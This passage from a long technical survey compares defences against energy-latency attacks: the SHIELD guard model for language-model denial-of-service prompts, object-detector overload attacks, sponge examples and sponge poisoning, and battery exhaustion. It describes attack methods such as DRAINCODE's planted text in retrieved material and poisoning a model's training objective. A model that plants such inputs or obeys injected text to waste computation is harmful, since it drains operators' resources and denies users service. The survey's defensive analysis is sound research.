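On ResNet-18, an alarm set low enough to catch typical crafted images would also go off for some ordinary ones. On DenseNet-121, there is a gap between the two groups, so a monitor might work. False alarms would be a particular problem for a camera pointed at the sky or used under water, where flat images are normal, and retraining may be more useful there than an alarm. Retraining ResNet-18 on about 2,500 flat images raised the share of zeros on similar images by 4.5%.

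Little depends on this for image classifiers, because attacks barely raise their energy use.

### SHIELD

Attacks on language models can consist of fluent, sensible text, which leaves a filter no odd pixels or nonsense words to find. Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues (2026), in *SHIELD*, therefore use a second language model to judge each request before the main model sees it. Their system has three stages:

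1. It compares the request with a database of known attacks and rejects it if the meaning is too similar.
2. It searches the request for exact fragments of known attacks.
3. It asks the second model whether the request seems designed to waste computation.

Two simpler filters served as baselines for SHIELD. One rejects text to which a language model assigns a low probability, and the other uses a language model to judge whether the text is harmful. The scores below combine the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and 100 is perfect.

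| Attack | Kind of text | Improbable-text filter | Harmful-text filter | SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDoS | Fluent | 36.5 | 87.6 | 100.0 |
| GCG-DoS | Nonsense | 96.1 | 96.9 | 99.9 |
| EOGen | Mixed | 95.8 | 81.3 | 95.3 |
| RL-GOAL | Nonsense | 99.2 | 93.7 | 99.6 |

SHIELD has a clear advantage over the simple filter for improbable text on fluent attacks. On the other three attacks, the filter came within four points of SHIELD, and it did slightly better than SHIELD on EOGen.

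The first two stages take 97 and 63 milliseconds, and the third takes 1,600. The researchers point out that catching an attack early avoids the slow third stage. But legitimate requests have to pass all three, so their users wait about 1.8 seconds before the main model starts. That delay might be acceptable for a long report but not for a quick translation.

SHIELD also updates its defences after an attack succeeds. When an attack gets through and the main model produces an abnormally long answer, the system tests parts of the request on an isolated copy of the model to find the part responsible. It adds that part to the database and, if the attack is of a new type, rewrites the second model's instructions. This should stop the attack from working repeatedly, but it doesn't prevent the first success.

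Attackers could also target the second model, and Gu and colleagues list an attack on guard models of this sort. Sivaroopan and colleagues would protect it with a hard limit on tokens, the kind of control that detection was supposed to make unnecessary. The second model only has to give a verdict, so an operator can allow it very few tokens and treat any request that exhausts them as suspicious.

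Detection can also refuse legitimate work. SHIELD's designers set the first stage's threshold high enough to produce no false alarms in a validation set of 100 requests. Even if all 100 had been ordinary, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence). On a service with a million ordinary requests a day, 3% would be 30,000 refusals, compared with the 1,000 refused by the 40-joule cut-off in the earlier example.

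### Average cost and maximum cost

The main objection to all these defences is that they reduce the resources an attack uses on average without guaranteeing a maximum. Wang and colleagues' training target is an average number of boxes, so a particular image can still produce far more. A pruned language model uses less computation per token but can generate just as many tokens. A detector does not reduce the resources used by an attack it misses.

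How much this matters depends on the harm. Suppose a detector misses 1% of attacks. If the attacker wants to drain a battery, blocking the other 99% is nearly as good as blocking them all. If the attacker needs only one missed deadline, 100 independent attempts give a chance of

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

that at least one gets through.

Attackers also adapt, so the 1% may not last. Of the three detectors that ReasoningBomb evaded, the one that examined both the prompt and the output missed 98.4% of attacks, hardly better than the two that examined only one of these. SHIELD scored much better, but its designers tested it on attacks taken from earlier work, so its scores don't show how it would perform against an attacker trying to fool it.

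### Using resistance and limits together

Defenders of resistance can reply that nobody has to choose. *GateDrain* describes limits on admitted work as complementary to making the model's predictions robust.

The earlier cut-off example shows what combining a detector with a cut-off could achieve. An attack run uses 300 joules without a cut-off and 40 joules with one. Suppose 100,000 attacks arrive in a day and a detector blocks 95% of them, ignoring the detector's own energy use.

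| Defence | Energy used by attacks | Energy used if attackers learn to evade the detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 MJ | 30 MJ |
| Detector only | 1.5 MJ | 30 MJ |
| Cut-off only | 4 MJ | 4 MJ |
| Both | 0.2 MJ | 4 MJ |

A working detector removes most of the waste that the cut-off permits, and the cut-off limits the loss to 4 megajoules if the detector fails. The cut-off also covers energy-intensive inputs that a detector would not be expected to flag, such as random text or an unusually difficult question. A large guard model would use energy on every request, including ordinary ones, and could easily use more than it saved.

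Resistance would also help an object detector that has a cap on the number of objects, because confident false objects can crowd out real ones under the cap. A model trained to produce fewer false objects would leave more room for real ones, and the cap would still limit the work if the training failed. Wang and colleagues did not test their detector with such a cap, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

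PD3F, a defence for language-model services, already combines the two approaches by giving suspicious requests lower priority and ending excessively long answers early. Gu and colleagues report that it increased the number of users a service could handle under attack by up to 500%. Sivaroopan and colleagues object that it penalises individual users, so an attacker with many accounts could avoid the penalties.

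A detector and a cut-off used together would still let through an input that looks ordinary and uses 39 joules, nearly four times the average. An attacker could send such an input repeatedly.

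## The case that existing limits already contain most attacks

Training a model to resist attacks, capping its work and reserving capacity all have drawbacks, so they are worthwhile only if attacks would otherwise do real harm. Some researchers doubt that most published attacks would do so. They argue that the largest slowdowns appear in unusual test settings and that ordinary software already limits how much work one input can cause. The most thorough evidence for this view concerns attacks on non-maximum suppression (NMS) in object detectors.

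### Repeating the attacks in realistic settings

In *Latency NMS Attacks*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2025) developed a framework called EVADE to test whether attacks that work in a paper would also work in practice. They tested the four NMS attacks with public code (Daedalus, Phantom Sponges, Overload and Beyond PhantomSponges) and generated 114 sets of attack images. According to a survey by Gu and colleagues, the study covered seven hardware platforms, fifteen models from the YOLO family of detectors, three export formats and three image collections.

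The attacks were very specific to their targets. Images made for one version of YOLO did not work on another, or on a larger or smaller model of the same version, so an attacker would have to know exactly which model a system uses. Phantom Sponges and Beyond PhantomSponges each create a single pattern meant to work on any picture, but the patterns failed on a different image collection, even when both collections showed road scenes.

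Changing the file format did not stop any of the four attacks, and Overload also worked on quantised models, which store numbers at lower precision to run faster. Wang and colleagues had already found that Overload slowed detectors exported to two common formats, ONNX and TensorRT. The slowdown ranged from 1.1 to 13.5 times, so the same attack can be harmless or severe depending on the model and device.

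An attacker who doesn't know the exact model still has some options. Chen and colleagues report that a single image can carry an attack on several models at once, which would help someone who had narrowed the target down to a few candidates. Gu and colleagues describe an attack called Steal Now, Attack Later, which required no knowledge of the models and made several common detectors and Google's commercial vision service detect false objects. It cost less than a dollar per image, but its developers did not report how much it slowed any deployed device.

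### Time budgets

Monteuuis and colleagues timed NMS alone on each platform, rather than timing every attack on every platform. They used artificial sets of boxes of different sizes and compared the results with budgets of 100 to 500 milliseconds for the tasks that depend on a detector. When NMS ran on a GPU, the detectors could not produce enough candidate boxes to exceed those budgets.

The detectors' own limits are important to this result. YOLOv5 passes at most 25,000 candidates to NMS, and YOLOv8 at most 8,000. Both are below the 30,000 that the Ultralytics software allows, so the software's limit never takes effect. YOLOv8's lower limit reduces the number of possible pairs from about 312 million to 32 million. This makes a clear difference when NMS runs on an ordinary processor, where attacks on YOLOv5 could reach a threshold of 2 seconds but attacks on YOLOv8 stayed below 500 milliseconds.

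Whether an attack looks dangerous also depends on the deadline. Only the most aggressive setting of the Groundswell attack, which left the detector finding 18% of the original objects, exceeded the attack's 30-millisecond budget. A gentler setting, which left the detector finding 64%, stayed within the budget. The table compares both settings and Chen and colleagues' Overload results with three possible deadlines.

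| Attack and hardware | Total time | 30 ms deadline | 100 ms deadline | 500 ms deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groundswell, gentler setting, desktop GPU | 24.0 ms | Met | Met | Met |
| Groundswell, most aggressive setting, desktop GPU | 41.4 ms | Missed | Met | Met |
| Overload, median attack image, Jetson NX board | about 217 ms | Missed | Missed | Met |

The Overload result is hard to reconcile with the lower end of EVADE's range. The small board and the particular NMS software probably explain the difference, since Overload describes NMS time as negligible on high-end GPUs.

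Gu and colleagues point out that the acceptable delay for a vehicle depends on factors such as its speed, its braking distance and how often its sensors take a reading. At 20 metres per second, a car travels 60 centimetres in 30 milliseconds and 10 metres in half a second. EVADE's conclusion is therefore reassuring for a system that can wait half a second, but much less so for one that must react to every camera frame.

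### What the cap of 10 boxes shows

EVADE's best-known result concerns the cap on the number of boxes that NMS returns. The original evaluations of the four attacks had raised this cap from its default of 300 to 30,000, which Monteuuis and colleagues considered unrealistic for most uses. With the default cap, the attacks made the detector return 152 to 300 boxes. When the researchers lowered the cap to 10, the detector returned 6 to 8, compared with 5 for ordinary images.

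This is an emission cap, so the count does not show how long NMS took. With a cap of 10, the count could not have exceeded 10 under any attack.

A formula that Chen and colleagues fitted to their own measurements suggests how little NMS time would have changed:

time = s × (C² + B × C)

Here C is the number of candidates entering NMS, B is the number of boxes it outputs, and s is a constant that depends on the hardware. With 20,000 candidates, lowering B from 300 to 10 reduces the time by only about 1.4%. The reduction is even smaller in Ultralytics, because its NMS routine does not stop when it reaches the cap.

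The lower cap does protect the next program from receiving too many boxes in a single frame. But the researchers chose a cap of 10 because it matched the largest number of objects in a single image from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and a crowded street can easily contain more.

Their other two defences, an image purifier and JPEG compression, act before the detector runs, so they could plausibly reduce the number of candidates. The purifier gave consistent results, but compression did not, leaving 64 boxes when the researchers used Daedalus against YOLOv12n, a newer detector.

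Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that NMS attacks "in their current form" are "just fantasy". That is too strong for a study of one detector family, particularly as it leaves out DetStorm, a relevant attack that two of them helped to develop. DetStorm, which Muller, Song and colleagues describe in *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception*, uses a projector to create false objects. Gu and colleagues report that it increased the number of detected objects by an average of 506% and caused delays of up to 8.1 seconds, far beyond any of EVADE's budgets. Monteuuis and colleagues left it out because its code was not public. They argue that it shares the weaknesses of Phantom Sponges but did not test this.

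### Image classifiers

The sceptics have a stronger case on image classifiers, where sponge examples raised energy use by only a few per cent even in the original study. The later SkipSponge paper, earlier titled *The SpongeNet Attack*, could not reproduce those results. However, the increases it found were close to the original figures, at most about 3% according to Gu and colleagues, so the failure matters less for the size of the threat than it might seem. Both studies suggest that an operator can tolerate the extra energy.

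Attackers who can alter the model do somewhat better. SkipSponge changes a trained network's biases, which are constants it adds to its intermediate values. This raised energy use by 1.4% to 13.1%, depending on the model and the images. The increase from sponge poisoning reached about 57% on a simulated chip. Both attacks require access that someone who only submits images does not have.

*The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* came closer to reproducing the original attack, although it measured the density of non-zero values instead of energy. For the original study's two ways of making sponge images, its densities differed from the published ones by an average of 0.038 and 0.023. These differences are small compared with a typical density of about 0.5, but large compared with the attack's effect on ResNet-18, which was to raise density by about 0.08.

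The study also found that an attacker hardly needs to craft anything. Almost flat images, whose pixels differed only by small random amounts, produced about as many non-zero values as the crafted images.

| Network | Average ordinary image | Better of the two crafting methods | Almost flat images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.592 | 0.672 | 0.710 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.517 | 0.593 | 0.600 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.506 | 0.584 | 0.580 |
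| DenseNet-121 | 0.511 | 0.581 | 0.578 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.397 | 0.467 | 0.462 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.478 | 0.556 | 0.530 |

The early layers of these networks detect small patterns, and a flat image has none, so most of their outputs are close to zero. Batch normalisation then rescales and shifts the outputs, more often upwards than downwards in the networks tested. Because a flat image's outputs are so close together, a small upward shift can make nearly all of them positive. The next step replaces only negative numbers with zero, so it produces few zeros. A textured image gives a wider spread of outputs, so the same shift moves fewer of them above zero.

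An attack that uses a flat picture is easier to carry out, since anyone can produce one without access to the model. It is also less alarming, because an outdoor device has to handle images of clear sky anyway.

### When a slower step makes the whole system late

Attack studies often report how much they slow one step, which may be only a small part of the total time. Suppose a system normally takes time T, and one step accounts for a share f of it. If an attack makes that step A times slower, the rest still takes (1 − f)T and the step takes fAT. The total is

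(1 − f)T + fAT = T × [1 + f(A − 1)]

so the whole system slows by a factor of 1 + f(A − 1). It misses a deadline D only if this total is longer than D. Gu and colleagues rearrange the condition to show how severe the slowdown of the step must be:

A > 1 + (D/T − 1)/f

Suppose a system normally takes 50 milliseconds, 5 of them on one step, and has a deadline of 100. To make the system miss its deadline by slowing only that step, an attack must make the step take more than 11 times as long. At exactly 11 times, the step takes 55 milliseconds and the rest takes 45, so the system finishes just in time.

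| Share of normal time taken by the attacked step | Slowdown above which the system is late |
|---|---|
| 5% | 21 times |
| 10% | 11 times |
| 50% | 3 times |
| 95% | 2.05 times |

Some large figures look less serious once the formula is applied. Gu and colleagues report that the attack in *Beyond PhantomSponges*, by Schoof, Koffas and colleagues, increased NMS time by up to 550%, making it 6.5 times as long. If NMS normally took a tenth of the total time in the example, the system under this attack would still finish in 77.5 milliseconds, well before its deadline.

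Other slowdowns remain serious. SlowTrack, the attack on object trackers, slowed tracking by an average factor of 454 and the whole camera system by a factor of 28. Judging by those averages, tracking normally took about 6% of the system's processing time, but few systems could meet their deadlines when running 28 times slower.

An existing limit can be enough if it keeps A below the threshold. Some vision models save computation by ignoring unimportant parts of an image, and an attack can at most make them process the whole image. Gu and colleagues cite DeSparsify, which increased the arithmetic in such models by 44 to 100%. If running time rose by the same proportion, even doubling the time of the entire 50-millisecond pipeline would bring it to 100 milliseconds, which still meets the deadline.

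The formula applies when the steps run one after another and the attack changes nothing else. If the attacked step runs alongside a longer one, the delay may not affect the total. But if the steps share a processor or memory, slowing one may slow the others and make the total delay larger than the formula predicts.

The attacker may also be able to choose which steps run. Gu and colleagues describe AESOP, an attack on systems that combine several models and use one model's output to determine which models run next. Attacking the most vulnerable single model increased the amount of arithmetic 117-fold, while steering the system onto a compute-heavy path increased it 2,407-fold. An engineer who measured each step's share of the running time on ordinary inputs would underestimate the danger.

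### Delays that build up

The formula also treats each frame separately, whereas a tracker keeps objects from earlier frames. Suppose a frame normally takes 50 milliseconds to process, and each attacked frame leaves enough false objects to add 5 milliseconds to every later frame. After eleven attacked frames, the total reaches 105 milliseconds and the system misses its 100-millisecond deadline. At ten frames a second, this would take just over a second. The delays would continue after the attack stopped, until the tracker discarded the false objects.

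EVADE's box counts do not cover accumulation in a tracker. Under the default cap, NMS returned 152 to 300 boxes. If a tracker kept each one for 30 frames, and the attacker moved the boxes around as SlowTrack does, the tracker's pool could grow to between 4,560 and 9,000 objects.

Trackers can also help the defender, because they smooth over brief errors by the detector. Gu and colleagues cite a study finding that an attack on a detector may have to succeed more than 98% of the time to change what the tracker reports. This makes occasional false boxes less worrying, but it gives little reassurance about an attack designed to overload the tracker itself.

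Deadline misses do occur on real hardware. SlowTrack made the undefended Jetson board in the TrackShield tests miss its deadline on every frame. TrackFlood's nearly invisible pattern caused no misses with the same tracker, so a vulnerable tracker does not always make the system late.

These attacks generally assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the model, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge seems impractical in the real world. Some of the most dramatic results come from simulators or digital images, and none of the perception attacks that Gu and colleagues compare had a full road test.

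The closest example is CP-FREEZER, an attack on cars that share sensor data by radio. Its messages slowed processing more than 90-fold, to over 3 seconds per frame, and every attack succeeded on a test system with real vehicles. It overloads the step that combines data from several cars, so EVADE's findings about NMS do not apply.

### Language models

EVADE and the classifier studies provide little evidence about language models, where the attacked step, generating tokens, takes up most of the time on a long answer. If generation takes 95% of the normal total time and the deadline is twice that total, the system misses the deadline once generation takes just over twice as long as usual. The attack by Miao and colleagues lengthened one model's answers more than thirtyfold.

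Attackers also face fewer practical obstacles, because they can send a prompt to an online service or hide one in a document that the model will read. They don't need a camera to capture a carefully designed pattern.

The main existing protection is the maximum answer length, which the operator chooses. If a service's answers average 400 tokens, a limit of about 820 tokens would let it meet the deadline just described. But the earlier question about someone's age took 1,060 tokens of reasoning, so that limit would also cut off some ordinary answers. Operators therefore have good reason to set much higher limits, which let attackers force longer answers.

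Gu and colleagues cite a study in which longer answers did less damage to a service handling many requests at once than direct pressure on its shared memory and scheduling system did. This gives some support to scepticism about the threat from output length alone, but operators of such services still have to worry about the more damaging pressure on memory and scheduling.

Meeting every deadline doesn't prevent extra energy use either. On the Jetson NX board, the Overload attack raised the median time per image from about 16 milliseconds to 217, so a task with a 500-millisecond budget would still typically finish on time. If the board drew a steady 10 watts while working, each image would use about 2.2 joules instead of 0.16, and a battery-powered camera would use that extra energy on every attacked frame.

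## Does a limit on each inference protect a battery?

Shumailov and colleagues expected a cut-off to be enough in many cases where an attacker wants to drain a battery. A cut-off does restrict how much energy one inference can use. But the battery also has to power every other inference, and the device itself while it waits. Over a period T, the total is

E_total = N × E_run + P_idle × T + W × E_wake

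where N is the number of runs, E_run their average energy, P_idle the power the device draws while waiting, W the number of times it wakes from sleep and E_wake the energy of each wake-up. A cut-off sets a maximum for E_run. It leaves N and W free, and an attacker who can send requests may control both.

### How long a phone lasts

Suppose a phone battery holds 54 kilojoules (15 watt-hours) and an ordinary inference uses 1 joule. Counting inference energy only, one run per second empties the battery in 15 hours. If an attacker sends inputs at the same rate that would each use 30 joules, and the phone stops each run at 4 joules, the battery lasts 3.75 hours, a quarter of the usual time, even though the cut-off worked on every run.

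Without the cut-off, one 30-joule run per second would require 30 watts and empty the battery in half an hour, but a phone cannot draw that much power for long. If its chip draws at most 5 watts, each run takes at least six seconds, so one request per second keeps the chip constantly busy. The battery lasts 3 hours under that load, so the cut-off adds only 45 minutes at this request rate. The table shows other rates.

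| Requests | Ordinary inputs, 1 J | Attack inputs stopped at 4 J | Attack inputs with no limit, 30 J |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per minute | 900 hours | 225 hours | 30 hours |
| One every 10 seconds | 150 hours | 37.5 hours | 5 hours |
| One per second | 15 hours | 3.75 hours | 3 hours |
| One after another without a pause | 3 hours | 3 hours | 3 hours |

A cut-off protects a battery very effectively when requests are rare, but achieves nothing when they arrive without a pause. In that case an attacker doesn't need sponge examples, because ordinary inputs keep the chip just as busy.

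The claim that a limit on each inference protects a battery fits poorly with the attacker Shumailov and colleagues assumed, who faces no rate limit. They also pointed out that someone could drain a device with ordinary images that use more energy than most, which a cut-off has to let through. The claim is much more convincing for a translation app whose owner types in a few sentences an hour.

A limit on each inference does not cover the energy the phone uses while idle or waking up. Suppose the phone draws 0.05 watts while asleep, enough for 300 hours on standby, and uses 2 joules each time a request wakes it. With one request per minute, it would last only 180 hours, or 40% less, even if the cut-off were zero joules and the model never ran.

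### Sleep deprivation

Stajano and Anderson (1999) described this problem in *The Resurrecting Duckling*, long before sponge examples. They considered small wireless devices that save energy by sleeping most of the time, such as a thermometer that sends its readings to anyone who asks. An attacker could keep such a device awake with legitimate requests until its battery ran out, an attack they called "sleep deprivation torture". Unlike someone overloading a server, the attacker can leave once the battery is flat, and the device stays disabled.

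In *Denial-of-Service Attacks on Battery-powered Mobile Computers* (2004), Martin, Hsiao and colleagues measured three battery-draining attacks on a laptop and a handheld computer.

| Attack | Extra power, laptop | Extra power, handheld |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated logins with a wrong password | about 15% | about 30% |
| An animated picture whose frames are all identical | 80% | 167% |
| A malicious program that keeps the memory busy | 125% | 179% |

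The picture is the closest precursor to the sponge example. It looks still and the program displaying it is sound, but the data alone make the machine work harder. Martin and colleagues thought this kind of attack was probably the hardest of the three to defend against.

They also gave a formula for battery life, as a fraction of what the device would achieve if it slept all the time:

life = 1 / (1 − D + R × D)

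D is the share of time the device is active, and R is its active power divided by its sleeping power. For handheld devices of the period, they cited a D of 0.0035, or about five minutes a day, and an R between 30 and 280. They estimated that an attack that keeps the device permanently active, raising D to 1, would shorten battery life by a factor of 30 to 280. Compared with normal use, however, their formula gives a factor of 27 to 142. The estimate leaves out the energy used during the five minutes of normal activity, which at the highest R is half of the day's total.

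The imaginary phone has an R of 100 (5 watts divided by 0.05 watts), so constant activity cuts its battery life from 300 hours to 3. The formula does not include the size of each inference.

### Working out a limit from the battery

Martin and colleagues also proposed a limit per request, but they derived it from the battery instead of from normal use. If the battery holds energy E and the device has to last for a time L, then the part of a request that takes time T may use at most

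e ≤ E × T / L

They called the maximum the "crippling energy level". A request that stays below it is harmless even if an attacker repeats it continuously.

For the phone to last 15 hours on 54 kilojoules, it can use an average of 1 joule per second. A 4-joule run on a 5-watt chip takes only 0.8 seconds, so it uses energy at five times that rate. Waiting 3.2 seconds before the next run would bring the average back down to 1 joule per second. A limit on each inference can therefore protect a battery if it also sets a minimum wait before the next one.

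The 2004 proposal instead let a stranger's request use energy up to the limit, and required a further identity check for anything more demanding. The checks had to stay below the limit, since otherwise an attacker could drain the battery by repeatedly failing them. The team had not finished building the system, so the paper has no test of how well this worked.

### A budget that refills

A cumulative budget is more flexible than fixed pauses, which are inconvenient for a person who wants three quick answers and then nothing for an hour. Suppose the phone keeps an energy allowance for inference that holds up to 600 joules and refills at 1 joule per second. In t seconds, inference can use no more than 600 + t joules, so the battery lasts at least 14 hours and 50 minutes whatever inputs the phone receives.

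A run's energy use isn't known in advance, so the software should start a run only if the remaining energy budget covers the most it could use, which is the cut-off threshold. The budget and the cut-off therefore belong together, because without a cut-off the last run could go far over the budget.

If an attacker sends one 4-joule request per second, the allowance shrinks by 3 joules per second and runs out after about 200 seconds. From then on, the phone can accept only about one request in four. The budget protects the battery, but most of the owner's requests fail too because they compete with the attacker's for the same allowance.

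Stajano and Anderson discussed the objection that an attacker could deny service to legitimate users in this way, and the suggestion that the device should identify and block the attacker instead. They replied that tracking who sends what takes a lot of storage, and that the attacker could use several routes. Refusing inferences is also a milder failure than a flat battery, because the phone can still make calls and inference becomes available again a few seconds after the attack stops.

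They preferred to reserve resources for the most important uses. On the phone, the owner's requests could have a separate energy allowance that refills at 0.25 joules per second, leaving 0.75 joules per second for everyone else's.

| Control | Battery life under attack | Owner's requests |
|---|---|---|
| 4-joule cut-off only | 3.75 hours | Accepted until the battery is flat |
| Cut-off and shared budget | at least 14.8 hours | About one in four accepted |
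| Cut-off and separate allowance for the owner | at least 14.8 hours | Accepted, up to one every 16 seconds |

This works only if the phone can tell which requests are the owner's.

### Attacks that stay below the threshold

A cut-off helps most against an attack with a large amplification factor. NMTSloth, a 2022 attack on translation models, drained more than 30 times as much of a phone's battery as ordinary inputs did. Stopping each inference at four times the ordinary energy would cut that drain by about 87% for the same number of requests.

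The attacks in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* are much milder. They target spiking neural networks, whose artificial neurons exchange brief pulses called spikes. On chips built for these networks, each spike causes a little computation at every neuron it reaches, so a network with few spikes uses very little energy, which suits always-on sensors. The attacks change the input so that more spikes pass through the network.

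The study tested one version that computes a new change for every input and another that computes a single mask and applies it to all inputs.

| What the network recognises | Work, tailored change | Predictions kept | Work, reusable mask | Predictions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.50 times | 99.5% | 1.19 times | 91% |
| Spoken digits | 1.61 times | 99.9% | 1.24 times | 73% |
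| Hand gestures | 2.60 times | 98.5% | 1.09 times | 89% |

Both versions require full knowledge of the network. The tailored changes hardly affect the answers, so a user would have little reason to suspect anything. They are hard to use live, though, because computing one for a 1.45-second gesture took about four minutes on a data-centre GPU. The mask is weaker, but it only has to be computed once, which takes about a minute. The study suggests that a fixed light in front of the camera or a tampered sensor driver could then apply it continuously.

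The researchers estimated the energy figures by counting operations and multiplying by 23.6 picojoules, a published figure for the energy per operation on Intel's Loihi 1 chip. This ignores static power and the energy neurons use to update their internal state, so a real chip's total energy use would probably rise by a smaller percentage than the number of operations did.

For the gesture network, the mask adds an estimated 0.8 millijoules per inference, or about 70 joules a day at one inference per second. This is only 0.13% of the phone's battery, but the network uses so little energy that the proportional increase matters more. If the battery's 54 kilojoules powered only these inferences, they would last about 70 days normally, 64 days with the mask and 28 days with the tailored changes.

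Whether a percentile threshold would detect the attack depends on how much the energy of ordinary runs varies, and the study gives only averages. In the earlier log-normal example, ordinary runs averaged 10 joules, and a limit of 40 joules stopped one in a thousand of them. The next table multiplies the energy of every run in that example by factors from the study.

| Energy of every run multiplied by | Share of runs the 40-joule limit stops |
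|---|---|
| 1 (no attack) | 0.1% |
| 1.09 | 0.2% |
| 1.24 | 0.4% |
| 1.5 | 1.2% |
| 2.6 | 13% |

Even when an attack raises energy use to 2.6 times the normal level, seven in eight runs finish within the limit, and the limit lowers average energy use only from 26 joules to about 24. The weaker attacks would be almost impossible to distinguish from normal use by checking each run separately.

An average over many runs is far more sensitive. In the same example, the average of 1,000 runs varies by only about 1.6% through chance, so an increase of 9% would stand out after 17 minutes at one run per second. But changes in ordinary use can also shift the average. Hu, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Prompt Variations Affect Energy Consumption in On-Device LLMs?*, measured five small language models on mobile devices. Asking a model to reason step by step, or addressing it aggressively, consistently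 made it process more tokens. Adding irrelevant information to a question raised the energy per output token by up to 29% on one model. These models are not spiking networks, but an alarm set at 9% on a phone running one of them could go off because its owner had started phrasing questions differently.

Their measurements also complicate the use of token counts in place of joules. On three of the five models, an input token took three to six times as much energy as an output token, whereas Ruf and Detyniecki found that output tokens took more energy on a data-centre chip. Hu and colleagues attribute their result to the limited computing power and memory bandwidth of phones, and to software that does not process the prompt in parallel. Limiting only the length of answers on a phone would therefore leave a large part of the energy used by each inference uncontrolled.

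Older battery monitors tracked the whole device. In *Towards an Intrusion Detection System for Battery Exhaustion Attacks*, Nash, Martin and colleagues estimated power from measurements such as processor load and disk use, which would reveal little about a neural network running on a separate accelerator. *Battery Sensing Intrusion Protection for Wireless Handheld Computers* instead treats an unexplained rise in battery current as a warning. That current powers the screen and radio as well as the accelerator, so a change in screen brightness could easily hide a 9% rise in the energy used by one small network.

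### Models that waste energy on every input

Sponge poisoning creates a more basic problem, because it corrupts the measurements from which the owner sets the threshold. Cinà and colleagues consider an owner who pays another company to train a model. Training normally looks for parameters w that make the model's error L as small as possible. An attacker who controls part of the training instead looks for

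min over w of [ Σ L(x, y, w) − λ Σ E(x, w) ]

The first sum covers all the training examples, each with an input x and a correct answer y. The second covers only the examples the attacker controls, and controlling 5% of the training examples was enough. E estimates how many of the network's intermediate values are not zero, which are the ones a zero-skipping chip has to process. It adds up φ²/(φ² + σ) over every intermediate value φ. A zero contributes nothing, and when σ is very small, a clearly non-zero value contributes almost 1. The attacker sets λ, the weight given to wasting energy.

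Poisoning can raise a network's energy use without reducing its accuracy. One network trained on photographs of faces went from 77.1% to 79.7% accuracy after poisoning, while its energy use on the simulated chip rose by 57%, from 63% to 98% of what it would have used with no zero-skipping. Testing only the accuracy would not have revealed the attack.

The owner then runs ordinary inputs through the model and sets a limit at the 99.9th percentile. If poisoning raised the energy of every run on the imaginary phone by 57%, ordinary runs would average 1.57 joules and the limit would be 6.28 joules instead of 4. At one run per second, the battery would last 9.6 hours in normal use, down from 15, and no run would look unusual. If someone sent sponge examples at the same rate, each could use 6.28 joules before the limit stopped it. A 5-watt chip can't use that much in a second, so it would always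 be busy, and the battery would last 3 hours instead of 3.75, no longer than it would without a limit.

Measurements on real phones suggest a smaller effect. In *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023), a phone classified the same long series of images with clean and poisoned versions of MobileNetV3, a network designed for mobile devices. The clean version used 16% of the battery and the poisoned ones used 17 to 21%, depending on λ, an increase of up to about 31%.

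The researchers' current and voltage readings suggest a much smaller effect. During the main part of the test, the most heavily poisoned model drew 12% more power than the clean one but finished 9% sooner, which implies only about 2% more energy. The battery level is a coarse measure, and the phone was hot enough to throttle. On an older phone chip, the researchers could not draw a firm conclusion. Poisoning probably shortens battery life on some phones, but these tests don't establish by how much.

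An independent reference measurement could expose a tampered model. The obvious reference is a clean copy of the same network trained on the same data, but an owner who outsourced the training probably lacks the resources to train one. Figures for the same type of network trained on other images are a rough substitute. Cinà and colleagues found that the relative energy use of clean networks of one type differed by up to 14% between image collections. The comparison would therefore reveal an increase of 57%, but it could miss the weakest poisoning they report, which added about 12%. An attacker who knows the owner's energy requirement can also lower λ until the model meets it.

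The researchers tried to repair the poisoned networks by reversing the sign of the energy term and training them further. This cut the face network's energy from 98% of the maximum to 56%, but the energy of a network of the same type trained to recognise traffic signs fell only from 96% to 91%. A full repair took about as much computation as training from scratch, so the researchers advise throwing the model away. Pruning takes less computation, but the evidence for it is limited.

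A limit based on the energy available in the battery avoids the calibration problem, because it does not depend on how much energy the model normally uses. A poisoned model would get fewer runs from the same allowance, and the owner might notice that runs were being refused.

### Authentication, rest periods and reserves

Checking who is making a request is a good defence against strangers, and it would have blocked the login attack if the check itself used little energy. Stajano and Anderson worried that a small device out of reach of any central server could not check whether a stranger's credentials were valid. They proposed that a new device should treat the first person to give it a secret key as its owner, preferably receiving the key through direct electrical contact. The device could then also keep a separate energy allowance for its owner.

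Authentication does much less against hostile data that a legitimate user passes on. The animated picture reached its victims through a web page they had chosen to open. *DRAINCODE* (2026) describes a current version, in which an attacker plants text in material that a programming assistant looks up. In one example, the model wrote two correct lines of code and then added unnecessary ones until it reached its length limit. The person asking for the code would have passed any identity check. The researchers measured GPU energy in a data centre, so the result is little evidence about batteries. Authentication also can't screen what a camera sees, because there is no requester to check.

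A duty cycle limits the share of time a device may spend on inference, no matter who asks or which model it runs. If the imaginary phone restricts inference to 20% of the time, the formula of Martin and colleagues gives

300 / (1 − 0.2 + 100 × 0.2) ≈ 14.4 hours

even under constant attack. This depends only on 5 watts being the true maximum, which is easier to establish than the energy of every possible input. The price is that the device does nothing useful for 80% of the time. That might be acceptable for a soil sensor, but a security camera on the same schedule would miss most of what happened in front of it.

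Reserving energy protects whatever else the battery has to power. Suppose the phone refuses to run any model once its charge falls to 20%. An attack that uses 4 joules per second reaches that point after 3 hours and leaves 10.8 kilojoules, enough for 60 hours on standby. If the attacker keeps waking the phone once a minute, the reserve lasts only 36 hours, so the phone also has to stop listening for requests. Stajano and Anderson anticipated this when they suggested rationing even the time a device spends with its receiver switched on. They added that the device needs a good estimate of its remaining charge and must not use too much of that charge to make the estimate.

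A reserve is little help when inference is the essential function, as on a wearable heart monitor that has to analyse every few seconds of signal. The designer cannot pause or ration inference to save energy for something more important. If each analysis normally takes 1 joule and the cut-off is 4 joules, the battery must hold four times as much energy for inference to guarantee the same time between charges.

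## Do limits on separate steps protect a whole system?

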